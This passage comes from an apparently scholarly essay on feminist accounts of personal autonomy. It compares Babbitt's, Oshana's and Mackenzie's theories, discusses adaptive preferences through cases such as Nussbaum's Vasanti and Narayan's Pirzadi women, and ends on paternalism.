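One way to find out what someone really wants is to ask what she would choose if she knew more. In 1993 the philosopher Susan Babbitt considered a demanding version, based on the work of John Rawls, in which the person reasons well about how to achieve her ends, has complete information, and can vividly imagine the consequences of anything she might do. Babbitt thinks the Deferential Wife would still choose deference under these conditions, because "it is part of her social and historical identity to be inferior to men".

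If the Wife were shown a perfectly accurate film of the life she could have had in the city she preferred, with the friends she gave up, she might well see a woman who was neglecting her family. She would learn new facts, but she would judge them as a person whose role is to serve. In Babbitt's view, she doesn't have the sort of self that could be autonomous until she undergoes a conversion, after which habitual servility no longer defines her sense of who she is.

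Babbitt therefore measures autonomy against a person's objective interests, meaning those the person has whether or not she recognizes them. The most important is an interest in flourishing fully, with self-respect and dignity. A life of subservience conflicts with this interest, so the Wife doesn't choose it autonomously.

The argument about full information is convincing, but it shows only that information wouldn't change the Wife's mind. A committed pacifist might also keep her values however much she learned about war, and few people would think this showed she was damaged. Babbitt's verdict on the Wife must therefore rest on the claim that subservience is bad for her.

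In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Meyers reads Babbitt's view as so restrictive that someone from a marginalized group who has the talent to be a medical researcher can't autonomously choose to be a pharmacist instead. That is plausible if she gave up research because she thought people like her don't become scientists, but much less plausible if she chose pharmacy because she likes regular hours and talking to customers. The choice is the same in both cases, so whether it is autonomous depends on her reason for making it.

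Meyers also doubts that conversion is a reliable route to autonomy. Babbitt holds that someone can become more autonomous through a change she didn't autonomously choose. This probably happens, for instance when a crisis forces a woman out of a marriage and she discovers she likes making her own decisions. But Babbitt accepts that an involuntary change can also destroy autonomy, as when a cult leader turns someone into a mindless follower. Meyers objects that Babbitt must either explain how to tell good conversions from bad ones or leave the matter to luck. Asking the converts won't help much, since the cult member will also say she is glad she changed.

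### Governing oneself and choosing rightly

Sonya Charles, one of Meyers's critics, defended a strong substantive approach in 2010. She built on Stoljar's argument against procedural accounts and began to develop her own theory, which focuses on internalized oppression. On accounts like hers, a preference for subservience cannot be autonomous.

An advantage of focusing on internalized oppression is that the theory need not condemn every bad choice. A gambler who ruins himself is pursuing his own excitement, whereas a woman who believes that she exists to serve men has adopted a norm that mainly benefits men. One might say that men control her through that norm. But a norm can benefit other people without giving them control. Shoe companies profit when advertising persuades a man to take up running, and he may still run entirely for his own reasons.

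Benson's main objection to strong substantive theories is that they confuse ruling oneself with ruling oneself rightly. An independent country can pass foolish laws, for example, and a colony doesn't become self-governing because its foreign governor is wise. If the Wife's values are bad for her, that seems to show that she governs herself badly, but it would take a further argument to show that she doesn't govern herself at all.

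A strong substantive theorist could answer by ruling out only a few preferences, such as those for slavery or subservience. Unlike a preference for gambling, these concern who should be in control. It may seem odd to call someone's desire not to govern herself an exercise of self-government.

People can decide for themselves to give up control. Suppose a woman thinks for a year about selling herself into slavery, discusses it with everyone she trusts, and then signs the contract. She may act autonomously when she signs and lose her autonomy as a result. Her later life lacks autonomy because somebody owns her, whether or not her decision was autonomous. The case therefore gives more support to the view that autonomy requires certain circumstances than to the view that it rules out certain desires.

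It can also be hard to say what a preference is for. Martin discusses a Duke University student who took part in abusive, misogynistic pornography. She said in interviews that the work made her feel like a "strong, independent woman" and had given her back her agency. Her preference was for submission if we describe it by what she did on camera, but for something much like autonomy if we describe it by what she wanted from the work. Martin argues that oppression may have compromised her autonomy even though she was pursuing the right value, and that theories that look for internalized norms of subordination have trouble explaining this.

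Meyers adds that feminists' values are always open to dispute and have changed strikingly over time. Theorists who include the current ones in an account of autonomy may condemn women who thought carefully and reached another view, and praise women who never thought about it, such as a daughter who became a lawyer only because her feminist mother insisted. Meyers also thinks it is unfair to make a woman's autonomy depend on defying unjust norms, since social movements and powerful people should be mainly responsible for changing them.

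These points are less damaging than Benson's. A strong substantive theorist can admit that she may be wrong about which values are oppressive, and a definition can place an unwelcome burden on women without being false. But the theorist still has to explain why a preference with the wrong content isn't a person's own. Hill and Babbitt say more about what is wrong with the Wife's values than about why those values aren't her own.

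### Oshana on power over one's life

Oshana starts from a person's life as a whole and asks whether that person has actual power over its direction. In Veltman and Piper, Oshana states three conditions: an autonomous person has the ability to oversee the decisions, activities and relationships central to human agency, the warrant to do so, and the power to act on that ability.

In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Oshana describes "Taliban Woman", who accepts a life of extreme dependence out of religious piety. She may not earn her own living. Her husband has legal custody of their children, and his male relatives would get it if he died. She has no say in her daughters' schooling, must wear a burqa in public, and can travel only if a man gives permission and a male relative goes with her. If she shows any independence, she can expect swift and harsh punishment.

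Even if the woman approves of all this and has never wanted to do anything the men forbid, Oshana denies that she is autonomous, because other people decide whether her way of life continues. If she changed her mind about her daughters' schooling, her decision would have no effect. Oshana makes the same point about a feudal serf, whose lord controls the routine aspects of his life. A kind lord might never give an order the serf disliked, but the serf would still depend on the lord's kindness.

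Oshana's freed prisoner is the opposite case. He is mentally competent and has just left prison for ordinary conditions, but would rather go back. Oshana counts him as autonomous because nobody now controls his life. Wanting to return to prison doesn't take away his autonomy, though returning would.

These two cases show why Oshana's view is neutral about preferences. Taliban Woman and the prisoner both want to live under other people's direction, but Oshana reaches opposite verdicts on them because only Taliban Woman actually lives that way. A woman in Taliban Woman's position who longed for independence would be no more autonomous. Oshana says that an autonomous person can accept oppressive norms and value a subordinate role. Her one exception is someone who has absorbed such norms so deeply that she can no longer exercise practical control.

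Martin classes Oshana with the strong substantivists because Oshana's account limits the relationships in which an autonomous person can stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes her separately, which seems better here because a limit on relationships leaves people free to want whatever they like.

Oshana says the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". This is easy to accept if her husband controls the money and a divorced woman would struggle to find work or keep her friends, but harder to accept for Garnett's version of the Wife, who could safely start choosing her own clothes next week.

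Suppose the freed prisoner moves in with his brother and asks him each morning what to do. His brother has no power over him and would be relieved if he stopped asking. The prisoner now lives much as Garnett's version of the Wife does, under directions he can ignore whenever he likes. If Oshana says he has lost his autonomy, she has to explain what power he lacks, but if she says he keeps it, the Wife seems to be autonomous too. Oshana's best answer is probably the exception for deeply absorbed norms, but then the Wife would lack autonomy because of her psychology, not her social position.

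Oshana's view is much stronger where someone else actually has power. Her chapter discusses Shakila, an Afghan girl whom a family abducted at age eight and enslaved for about a year. They took her as compensation because her uncle ran off with a local leader's wife. Her captors beat her, withheld food and confined her for most of the day, until she escaped. Oshana argues, against Westlund, that it would have made no practical difference if Shakila had been older and had agreed to the arrangement.

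If an adult had agreed, we could still ask whether the agreement was really hers, which is what Westlund's theory is about. But she would have been just as hungry and just as unable to leave. Oshana suspects that Westlund wouldn't call such a life autonomous either. Oshana may be right, and Westlund could deny that the life is autonomous without giving up her view of what makes a commitment a person's own.

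### Equality and resistance

Christman accuses Oshana of building an egalitarian ideal into autonomy. He argues that, on her account, autonomous people must hold certain values or receive certain kinds of treatment, even if they don't endorse those values, and only an egalitarian society is compatible with personal autonomy. Martin reports that Christman calls it "dangerous" to define autonomy by egalitarian relationships, because this automatically makes a life of deference non-autonomous.

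The charge about values is mistaken, since the freed prisoner needn't value independence. The charge about treatment is correct, but it is less clear that the treatment has to be equal. A rich nobleman in a very unequal society may control his money, his movements and his marriage. He seems autonomous on Oshana's conditions, although his serfs are not. She requires that nobody dominate a person in the central areas of life. A society in which everyone met that condition would have to give up a good deal of hierarchy, though people could still differ in wealth and rank.

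Christman's deeper worry is that Oshana imposes a value on people who have considered and rejected it. Oshana grants that not everyone wants an autonomous life. Saying that a woman lacks autonomy doesn't imply that her life is bad, any more than saying that a monk lacks money implies that his is. A government that forced her to become autonomous would be imposing a value on her, but justifying that would require a further argument about what governments may do.

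The two also disagree less about politics than this dispute suggests. As Catriona Mackenzie explains in Veltman and Piper, Christman treats domination and unequal power as matters of justice. He thinks a legitimate democracy should guarantee basic rights and capabilities partly because these make autonomy possible. So he would also object to the laws that bind Taliban Woman, but would not conclude from them alone that she doesn't govern herself.

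Meyers objects that some people are "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who thrive when they have norms to oppose. A woman who ran a secret school for girls under the Taliban might be living exactly as she thought she should, and with more determination than most people in free countries. Benson's example is Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian human rights lawyer, who asserts her authority to speak for herself despite grave injustices against her. He wants a theory that can distinguish her from other Iranian women whose confidence the same restrictions have destroyed. Oshana's theory seems to treat them alike because they live under the same laws.

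She has a partial reply. A woman who runs a secret school has taken back some power over her life, so she can be more autonomous than her neighbors. But she also wants to teach openly, travel alone and keep her children if she divorces, and calling her fully autonomous already makes it harder to say what she is fighting for. Meyers's resisters do show that independent judgment can survive severe restrictions and that such women have some autonomy, but even those who thrive on resistance may still need a man's permission to visit a sister.

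In a post for the Blog of the APA, *The Politics And Metaphysics Of Freedom*, Emily McGill objects more generally to making freedom a part of autonomy. She discusses the 2014 Hobby Lobby case, in which the United States Supreme Court allowed some corporations to refuse, on religious grounds, to cover contraception for their employees. The dissent noted that almost one person in three would use a different kind of birth control if price didn't matter. McGill thinks a woman who wants an intrauterine device but settles for a cheaper method has less freedom but still governs herself, since she makes the best decision she can by her own values. In McGill's view, freedom supports autonomy but isn't required for it. She adds that the ruling wronged women by failing to respect their autonomy, which it could do only if they still had it.

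The example doesn't refute Oshana, because someone can lose an important option and keep control of her life as a whole. The argument about respect is more interesting, but it may rely on two meanings of "autonomy", control over one's life and the ability to run it. If a court imprisons an innocent man, it takes away his control and fails to respect his ability. The loss of control wrongs him because he still has that ability.

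### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie thinks that disputes like this arise because philosophers look for a single set of conditions for autonomy. She sympathizes with Oshana but finds her position "overly strong", since it is easy to find people who face severe constraints and clearly govern themselves. She proposes that autonomy has three dimensions, each of which comes in degrees:

- Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out important choices about one's life. It depends on outside conditions such as political rights, safety from violence, and access to education and work.
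- Self-governance is having the skills to make choices that fit one's identity and values. It includes the competence and authenticity conditions that most procedural theories discuss.
- Self-authorization is regarding oneself as having the authority to run one's life. It requires a person to hold herself accountable for her reasons and to have appropriate self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem. Other people must also recognize her as someone who can speak for herself.

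Each dimension affects the others. A girl who can't go to school has fewer opportunities and may get less practice at reasoning. She may come to believe that serious decisions aren't for people like her. But a limit on one dimension doesn't always reduce the others. Ebadi could have a great deal of self-governance and self-authorization while the law restricted her self-determination.

This distinction resolves much of the disagreement over resisters. They lack power over important parts of their lives, as Oshana argues, but they still think and choose for themselves, as Meyers argues. It also has practical uses, because changing a custody law is a different task from rebuilding someone's confidence. Mackenzie suggests setting different thresholds for different purposes. For democratic citizenship, she would require extensive opportunities but very little skill in self-governance. For medical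 decisions, she would look mainly at whether the patient is competent, whether her choice fits her values, and whether she can answer for it.

Martin gives a reason to welcome this flexibility. Theorists who want autonomy to protect people's choices tend to prefer a broad definition, so that more people qualify, while those who want to use it to criticize society tend to prefer a narrower one, because a broad definition may hide how society limits people. Both groups may be right for their own purposes.

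Many of the older disputes survive within each dimension, and Mackenzie says that her map doesn't settle them. One is whether the student's concern with her looks fits her own values or whether the fashion industry merely gave it to her. Mackenzie favors Christman's non-alienation condition for authenticity, so Benson's objection about the student applies to her view as much as to his. She also leaves open how to tell appropriate self-respect from misplaced self-respect.

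Mackenzie's scheme also accommodates some rival theories better than others. Oshana's conditions fit naturally under self-determination, and Friedman's and Meyers's under self-governance. Hill's diagnosis fits under self-authorization, because Mackenzie takes self-respect to mean regarding oneself as the moral equal of others. But Babbitt's claim that autonomous choices must serve a person's objective interests has no obvious place. By leaving it out, Mackenzie sides with the critics of strong substantive theories without refuting those theories.

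Critics might ask why we should keep the word "autonomy" if it covers three different things. Mackenzie answers that the concept plays an important part in many social practices and needn't express a single idea. This is reasonable, but sometimes we need a single answer about whether someone is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether any of the dimensions is necessary or sufficient for autonomy, and whether a person who satisfies only one could be fully autonomous. The Deferential Wife, for example, may have plenty of opportunities but very little sense of her own authority. Mackenzie can describe her more precisely than most rival theorists can, but has no general rule for deciding whether such a person is autonomous.

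### Verdicts on four cases

The table compares the accounts on four cases. Leila and Nadia are Westlund's two devout women. "Yes" means autonomous, and a dagger (†) marks a verdict inferred from the theory rather than stated by the theorist. Most verdicts on the prisoner are about his wish to go back to prison, but Oshana's is about his life, so her "yes" doesn't mean that the wish is his own.

| Account | Deferential Wife | Benson's student | Leila and Nadia | Freed prisoner |
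|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: wholehearted identification | Yes†: she is not divided about serving | Yes†, if she is not divided about the norm | Both†, if neither is divided about her faith | Yes†, if he wholeheartedly wants to return |
| Christman: no alienation from a value's history | Probably yes†: she is proud of her role | Yes†: she would find nothing to resist | Both†, if they accept how they came to believe | Depends† on how he judges what prison did to him |
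| Friedman: reflective endorsement | Yes†, to a lower degree, if service is her deepest commitment | Yes†, if she really cares about her looks | Both†, to a lower degree, if each has reflected | Yes†, if the wish reflects what he cares about |
| Meyers: skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction | Very little†: she seldom forms interests of her own | Depends† on whether she can imagine living without the routine | Leila more clearly†: she makes use of other people's views | Depends† on whether prison weakened his skills |
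| Stoljar and Charles: no internalized oppressive norms | No†: she acts on a false norm about wives | No†: she ties her worth to her looks | Neither†, if the norm of obedience is oppressive | Unclear†: his wish may not come from such a norm |
| Benson's later theory: worthiness to answer for oneself | No†, if she thinks herself unfit to direct her conduct | Possibly yes†: she can answer by standards she accepts | Either†, if she thinks herself worthy to answer | Depends† on whether he kept his sense of worth |
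| Westlund: answerability | Probably no†: she may only repeat other people's reasons | Yes†, if she takes criticism seriously | Leila yes, Nadia no: only Leila responds to criticism | Yes†, if he holds himself answerable for the wish |
| Hill's diagnosis, read as a theory of autonomy | No†: she does not respect herself as an equal | Unclear†: she doubts her looks, perhaps not her rights | Neither†, if each thinks she counts for less than a man | Yes†, unless he thinks he has no right to better |
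| Babbitt: objective interests | No: servility defines her sense of self | No†: the norm damages her self-respect | Neither†: both accept subordination | No†, if prison would keep him from flourishing |
| Oshana: power over one's life | No: she is in fact subservient | Yes†: nobody else controls her life | Neither†, if their husbands control what they do | Yes: nobody now controls his life |
| Mackenzie: three dimensions | Mixed†: little self-authorization, whatever her opportunities | Mixed†: good opportunities, doubtful self-esteem | Mixed†: limited opportunities for both, but only Leila is accountable | Mixed†: he has opportunities but may lack confidence or skills |

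## Telling servility from a bargain or a conviction

Hill invented the Deferential Wife and told us why she obeys, but with a real woman we can go only by what she does and what she chooses to say. If she follows her husband to a new city, it may be because she ranks his wishes above hers, because the family can't live on her salary, because her religion teaches that husbands should lead, or because she is afraid of him. Much of the philosophical work on such choices concerns adaptive preferences, but theorists use the term for different things, some of which have little to do with servility.

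### Sour grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares that they are too green. Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarianism. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, nobody harms the fox by keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor reason for leaving him without them.

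Elster thought this kind of adjustment happens "behind the back" of the person. He contrasted it with character planning, in which someone knows that an option is closed and deliberately cultivates other wants. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never makes this contrast precise. If the problem were only that the process is unconscious, hunger and tiredness would be suspect too. Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that part of their explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has them. Suppose a student learns that she can't afford medical school and soon finds that she dislikes doctors. She could hardly keep her low opinion of doctors if she saw that it came from being unable to afford the training. Another student who knows she can't afford medical school can deliberately develop an interest in teaching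 while fully aware of why she is doing it.

Elster also suggested a practical test. If someone wants to do something and is free to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped that desire. By this test the Deferential Wife, as Garnett describes her, has no adaptive preference, because she could safely refuse her husband. This conclusion seems hasty, because she may have learned to defer at twelve, when nobody would have let her live any other way, and kept the habit after the restrictions had gone.

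Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, objects that many sour-grapes adjustments are healthy. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave up the ambition when she saw she couldn't be. Elster was concerned with cases such as feudalism, under which people didn't aspire to political equality. She argues that to explain why their resignation is worse than hers, we need an account of what people have a right to, which Elster doesn't provide.

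### Vasanti and the widows

The economist Amartya Sen was less interested in people like the fox, who once wanted the grapes, than in people who never had the chance to want something, because they had gone without it all their lives or had learned that it was not for them. He cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, in which 45.6 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Widows in India tended to be particularly deprived of food and health care, so the women's answers were probably a bad guide to their condition. Nussbaum points out that the men's answers may have been distorted too, since people who are used to being looked after can feel unusually discontented when they lose the person who looked after them.

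Nussbaum's best-known example is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with an abusive husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, something women have to put up with when they depend on men and have left their own families for a husband's home. She did not yet think of it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left him and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

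Vasanti never decided that the abuse was acceptable, so she doesn't resemble the fox. Nussbaum wonders whether "preference" is the right word for Vasanti's attitude and calls her adaptation the shallowest of those she discusses. Vasanti stayed partly because of her situation. A woman who depends on her husband for housing may stay because she correctly judges that she has nowhere better to go.

Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, had adapted more deeply. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She saw none of this as wrong. Yet Nussbaum also calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity. A woman can therefore be resigned about money but not about violence, and an observer who had seen only how Jayamma accepted her wages might have wrongly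 expected her to accept being hit too.

Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had known nothing else and did not think of themselves as malnourished. After a government program taught them about health, they protested to local officials and demanded clean water and electricity. According to Nussbaum, they would not choose to go back. Their later view deserves more weight than their earlier one because they have lived both ways. But their earlier contentment probably came more from ignorance than from servility, and nothing in the story suggests that they thought their own interests counted for less than other people's.

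### Desires that serve oppression

The philosopher Ann Cudd prefers the term "deformed desires". On her account, oppressed people come to desire what oppresses them and turn away from goods they would otherwise want. Webster quotes Cudd's description of these desires as "adaptations to and for oppression", meaning that oppression produces them and they help to sustain it. This fits Benson's student well, because the beauty industry taught her what to want and her spending supports the industry.

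Cudd's definition is harder to apply to someone like Vasanti, who helped perpetuate her situation by staying but didn't desire the abuse. It also requires us to know what a woman would want if oppression had not shaped her. That is fairly easy to guess for a woman who no longer wants to go to university because none would take her. It is much harder for a devout woman such as Leila, whose faith has influenced nearly everything she cares about. Without her faith she would have wanted different things, but so would anyone who had grown up with different beliefs.

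Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences without a psychological explanation. Cudd, who reviewed *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Khader's three-part definition. An adaptive preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that do not favor it, and is one we believe the person might change if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions. Khader does not say that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray the women who hold such preferences as mere victims. She also doesn't think the preference must be irrational, unconscious or non-autonomous.

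An aid worker can therefore conclude that a woman's preference is bad for her without deciding that there is anything wrong with her mind. Khader describes three ways in which aid workers and other outsiders go wrong:

- They take a choice to reveal what someone wants most, when she is only making the best of a bad situation.
- They overlook a trade-off that someone else has imposed, in which a woman gives up one part of her well-being to protect another.
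- They mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

Her example of an imposed trade-off is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband. The woman has decided that the risk is worth taking to keep her income and physical safety. She isn't indifferent to her health, and she hasn't failed to stand up for herself.

Cudd asks why we should call this an adaptive preference. In her view, nothing is wrong with what the woman prefers, and her choice is bad only because her options are. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes a similar case, using a mother who can't feed her daughter and sees marriage to a financially stable man as the only way to keep the girl alive. She faces a terrible choice, and the paper argues that we should reserve "adaptive preference" for psychological traits. This seems right if the aim is to find out what a woman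 values. If we classify her choice with the student's beauty routine, we might try to change her attitudes when she needs money.

Someone can calculate well under pressure without being autonomous. Webster endorses Catriona Mackenzie's complaint that Khader conflates autonomous deliberation with the ability to choose effective means to one's ends. The woman who risks HIV chooses her means sensibly, but so might the Deferential Wife, who could be very good at working out how to please her husband. The women differ in whose ends they pursue, since the woman who risks HIV is protecting her own life.

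### The Pirzadi women's bargain

The Sufi Pirzadi women have said a lot about why they live in seclusion and veil in public. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, uses their comments against two stereotypes of women in other cultures. These are the "prisoner of patriarchy", who veils only because somebody forces her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy", who veils because she believes everything her culture has told her.

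The women's many complaints about the burqa and seclusion show that they are not dupes. They report that the burqa makes them giddy and faint in hot weather, and that they can't see properly and trip into drains. Some joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They say seclusion limits their schooling, makes it harder to shop or visit relatives, and has left them ignorant of much that happens around them, and they call themselves "frogs in a well".

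The women also have reasons of their own to continue wearing the burqa. It is part of how many of them see themselves, and Narayan reports that they would be more uncomfortable in public without it than they are wearing it in the heat. Their elders' approval matters to them, both emotionally and practically. The burqa also lets a woman in a hurry go out without changing her old clothes. She can even tell her husband that she is going to the bazaar and sneak off to the cinema with a friend, knowing that he wouldn't recognize her in the street.

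Compliance may also have a financial motive. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader 2020) notes that the veiled women in Narayan's example depend partly on income from a shrine, which attracts money because the women are visibly pure. Khader mentions this in an argument against paternalism, but it also bears on how to interpret the women's behavior, because they have a financial reason to look devout whether or not they are.

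Narayan describes all this as "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase Deniz Kandiyoti also uses. The women choose a bundle of things they want and things they don't, and they lack the power to separate them. A Pirzadi woman might gladly give up the burqa if she could keep her reputation, but she doesn't have that option. She is still making a choice, much like someone who takes a well-paid job with a long commute.

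One might object that a woman can bargain shrewdly with values she was never in a position to question. The trip to the cinema looks like a gain by anyone's standards, but higher standing than other Muslim women is a gain only to someone who already accepts that a veiled woman is worth more than an unveiled one. Benson's student could also list the benefits and drawbacks of her beauty routine, and her list would depend on the norm that worries Benson. The women's complaints therefore show that they are not dupes about everything, but not that a woman who grew up elsewhere would want each item in the bundle.

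Narayan has a partial answer in her remarks on arranged marriage. Many women she knew in India were under strong pressure to accept one, and she thinks some who gave in understood clearly what they were agreeing to. She suggests that people may see their situation more clearly when the pressure is blatant than when it is subtle. If so, a woman whose uncles argue with her for a year about a match may know more about why she marries than a student knows about why she straightens her hair. This is Narayan's considered judgment of women she knew, and it is hard to say how widely it holds. Still, it makes it risky to infer that people have internalized restrictions just because the restrictions are severe.

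### What an observer can know

Elizabeth Sperry uses this kind of caution to argue against strong substantive theories. Her paper *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013) is about Stoljar's theory and that of Anita Superson, who holds that deformed desires can't be a person's own. Sperry distinguishes six ways a choice can relate to a deformed desire and argues that the chooser is more autonomous in some than in others. To tell them apart, we would have to know how each woman made her decision, in her own social setting and over time. Sperry argues that Stoljar and Superson rely instead on abstract generalizations about what women in such positions must be thinking.

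A woman in Luker's study, for instance, might have wanted to prove her fertility only because the men she could marry cared about it. A theorist who calls her non-autonomous because of what she chose is wrong about her. To avoid this mistake, the theorist has to ask how she reasoned, and Sperry thinks this favors procedural or weak substantive accounts.

Stoljar's theory is about internalized norms, so it would exempt this woman too. Her definition can also be correct even if we often can't tell who satisfies it. Procedural theories have a similar problem, because nobody can see whether a woman would feel alienated from her values after long reflection under ideal conditions. So Sperry's argument is much stronger against diagnosing particular women from their choices than against Stoljar's definition. But Stoljar did apply her theory to particular women, and Sperry is right that such verdicts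 need evidence about how the women decided.

Observers also interpret the same facts differently. Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences*, surveyed ordinary people about a fictional woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her, but tended to regard these as rational, free and a reflection of her identity. They also showed some tendency to blame her. Their answers varied with their gender and politics, but not with the cultural setting of the story. The results suggest that many people don't share the intuition that attitudes adapted to oppression can't be autonomous, and that judgments about autonomy may depend partly on who makes them. A survey can't establish whether such a woman is free.

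### One refusal, four histories

Suppose four women each work in a hospital pharmacy and are each offered the job of running it. Each turns it down because her husband is taking a post three hundred miles away. When a colleague asks why, all four say, "His career comes first."

Helen is servile. If the colleague asks whether she wanted the job, she says that her husband will be much happier in the new city. If pressed, she might admit that she would have enjoyed the job and been good at it, but she says this as if it had no bearing on the decision. If asked why his career comes first, she says that it always has. She would have been just as ready to stay if he had preferred that.

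Now suppose that a hospital in the new city offers Helen the same job, so she no longer has to choose between the job and the move. She will probably ask her husband whether she should accept. If he likes the idea, she takes it and so defers to him again, though an onlooker may conclude that she had only lacked the opportunity. We could distinguish her from such a person by how she reacts when her wishes conflict with his and nothing but his wishes stands in her way.

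Helen's good mood is poor evidence either way, because Hill's Wife is happy too, and so are many people who have decided things for themselves. A flash of resentment may be more informative. Colburn recounts Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who badly wants not to wash the dishes but also wants to be rid of such desires. Friedman suggests that the disobedient desire may be the better guide to what would make her autonomous. If Helen snaps at her husband while they are packing and then apologizes for being selfish, her outburst may be the only sign of what she wants, or it may mean that she is tired of packing.

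Joanna has made a bargain. She tells the colleague that her husband earns twice what she does, that his new employer will pay for their son's therapy, and that she is furious about turning down a job she wanted. If the hospital doubled her salary, or her husband could work from home, she would take the job immediately. The Deferential Wife is different, since Hill specifies that she doesn't defer in exchange for anything.

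People can also find financial reasons for what they would have done anyway. If Joanna would still follow her husband even if she earned twice as much as he did, money isn't the whole explanation. Many couples never face that choice, so neither Joanna nor her colleague may know what she would do. She may also complain about the decision to her colleague but describe it as devotion when she talks to her mother-in-law, who is going to lend the couple the deposit for a house. And if she spends ten years without the career she wanted, she may come to think that running a pharmacy was never for her, which would make her much more like Elster's fox.

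Ruth acts from a religious conviction that she has thought about carefully. Her church teaches that a husband should make the final decision about where the family lives. She can explain why she believes this, what she has given up for it, and why she disagrees with a friend in the same congregation who kept her own job. More money or a better offer would make little difference to her, but a new reading of scripture might, and so might a few years of seeing how the teaching affects other marriages.

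Helen might be just as unmoved by money, so steadiness doesn't distinguish her from Ruth. Asking what would happen if the husband changed his mind doesn't help much either, because both women would then stay where they are. On Garnett's view, this may be enough to show that each lives under another person's rule. But Ruth's obedience probably has limits that her husband didn't set. If he wanted to take a job that she thought wicked, the faith that leads her to follow him would also give her a reason to refuse. Helen would defer to her husband's judgment about whether the job was wicked.

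A listener could still misjudge Ruth by giving too much weight to how well she talks. Some religious communities teach women to argue about doctrine, while others hardly ever ask them to explain themselves. A woman who can only say "it's what I believe" may have thought about it for years. If Ruth's parents and friends would stop speaking to her for changing her mind, she also has a strong motive not to look too hard at the objections, even if she sincerely believes that she has answered them. Stoljar would still call the norm false, but that is a criticism of what Ruth believes and doesn't explain how she came to act on it.

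Dana is afraid of her husband, who has hit her before and has told her what will happen if she makes him look small at work. She repeats his claim that his career comes first, with particular conviction when he is in the next room. She may add that she never wanted the job. Alone with a friend she trusts, she might say the opposite, or she might say nothing because she worries that he will find out.

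Dana's decision may be a sensible one, like that of the woman who risks HIV. She need not think her wishes count for less than his. A higher salary might not help her and could even put her in more danger. Khader discusses a woman whose husband becomes more violent as her earning power grows. Safety, such as a place to live where he can't find her, would widen Dana's options. Even then, she might not change her decision at once. She may doubt that the place is really safe, still love him, or believe, as Vasanti did, that this is what marriage is like.

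Dana has reason to hide any fear, so her not mentioning it is weak evidence that she isn't afraid. Hesitation and changes in her story are better evidence of fear, though a woman might also hesitate because she is shy or thinks her marriage is none of her colleague's business. If Dana escaped and still turned down the next promotion, fear would no longer be the obvious explanation. She might have discovered that she prefers dispensing medicines to managing people. Or she might have said she didn't want such a job so often that she came to believe it.

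## Whether a lack of autonomy justifies discounting a wish

Suppose Helen's sister thinks that Helen turned down the job of running the hospital pharmacy only because their parents taught her to put men first. On the morning of the move to the new city, the sister secretly cancels the removal van. If Helen found out, her sister might defend herself with this argument:

1. Helen's wish to move comes from oppressive socialization.
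2. Wishes that come from oppressive socialization are not autonomous.
3. Only autonomous wishes bar other people from interfering with someone for her own good.
4. So other people may override Helen's wish for her own good.

Narayan and Elizabeth Sperry would ask how the sister knows where the wish came from. She is right about Helen, but she could easily have been wrong. Joanna gave her colleague the same explanation Helen gave, but she was moving partly because her husband's new employer would pay for their son's therapy. If someone had canceled Joanna's van to free her from her upbringing, her son might have lost his treatment.

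Friedman, Christman, Meyers and Westlund all deny that an oppressive upbringing always makes the resulting wishes non-autonomous. Stoljar thinks it does, at least when a woman has internalized oppressive norms. But she need not conclude that others may override those wishes, because she, like Mackenzie and Daventry, denies that a wish must be autonomous to be protected from interference. Christman does want the limits on paternalism to depend on autonomy, but many women with oppressive upbringings can pass his test for it. So philosophers usually don't combine a demanding standard for autonomy with the view that people must meet it to be protected from interference.

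Oshana comes closest to accepting that a lack of autonomy justifies discounting a wish. Khader quotes her as saying that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a competent person's autonomy. But Oshana's reason is that people can give up power over their own lives, not that their upbringing makes their wishes suspect.

Even someone who accepts all three premises needs a further reason to cancel the van. A small child's wish to keep a worn-out blanket probably isn't autonomous, but that is no reason to throw the blanket away. Helen's sister would have to show that staying is better for Helen, and by enough to justify deceiving her and damaging her trust.

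### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill discussed a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thought anyone may grab him if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. This is soft paternalism, which means interfering with a choice because it isn't truly the person's own. Hard paternalism overrides a person's own choice because it is bad for her.

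Hard paternalism is much more difficult to defend. Mackenzie (2008), in *Relational Autonomy, Normative Authority and Perfectionism*, describes the usual assumption that autonomous people have the right to make their own decisions even if they don't always do so wisely. (Khader uses "hard paternalism" in another sense, for measures that attach a high cost to what someone has chosen, whether or not she chose it autonomously.)

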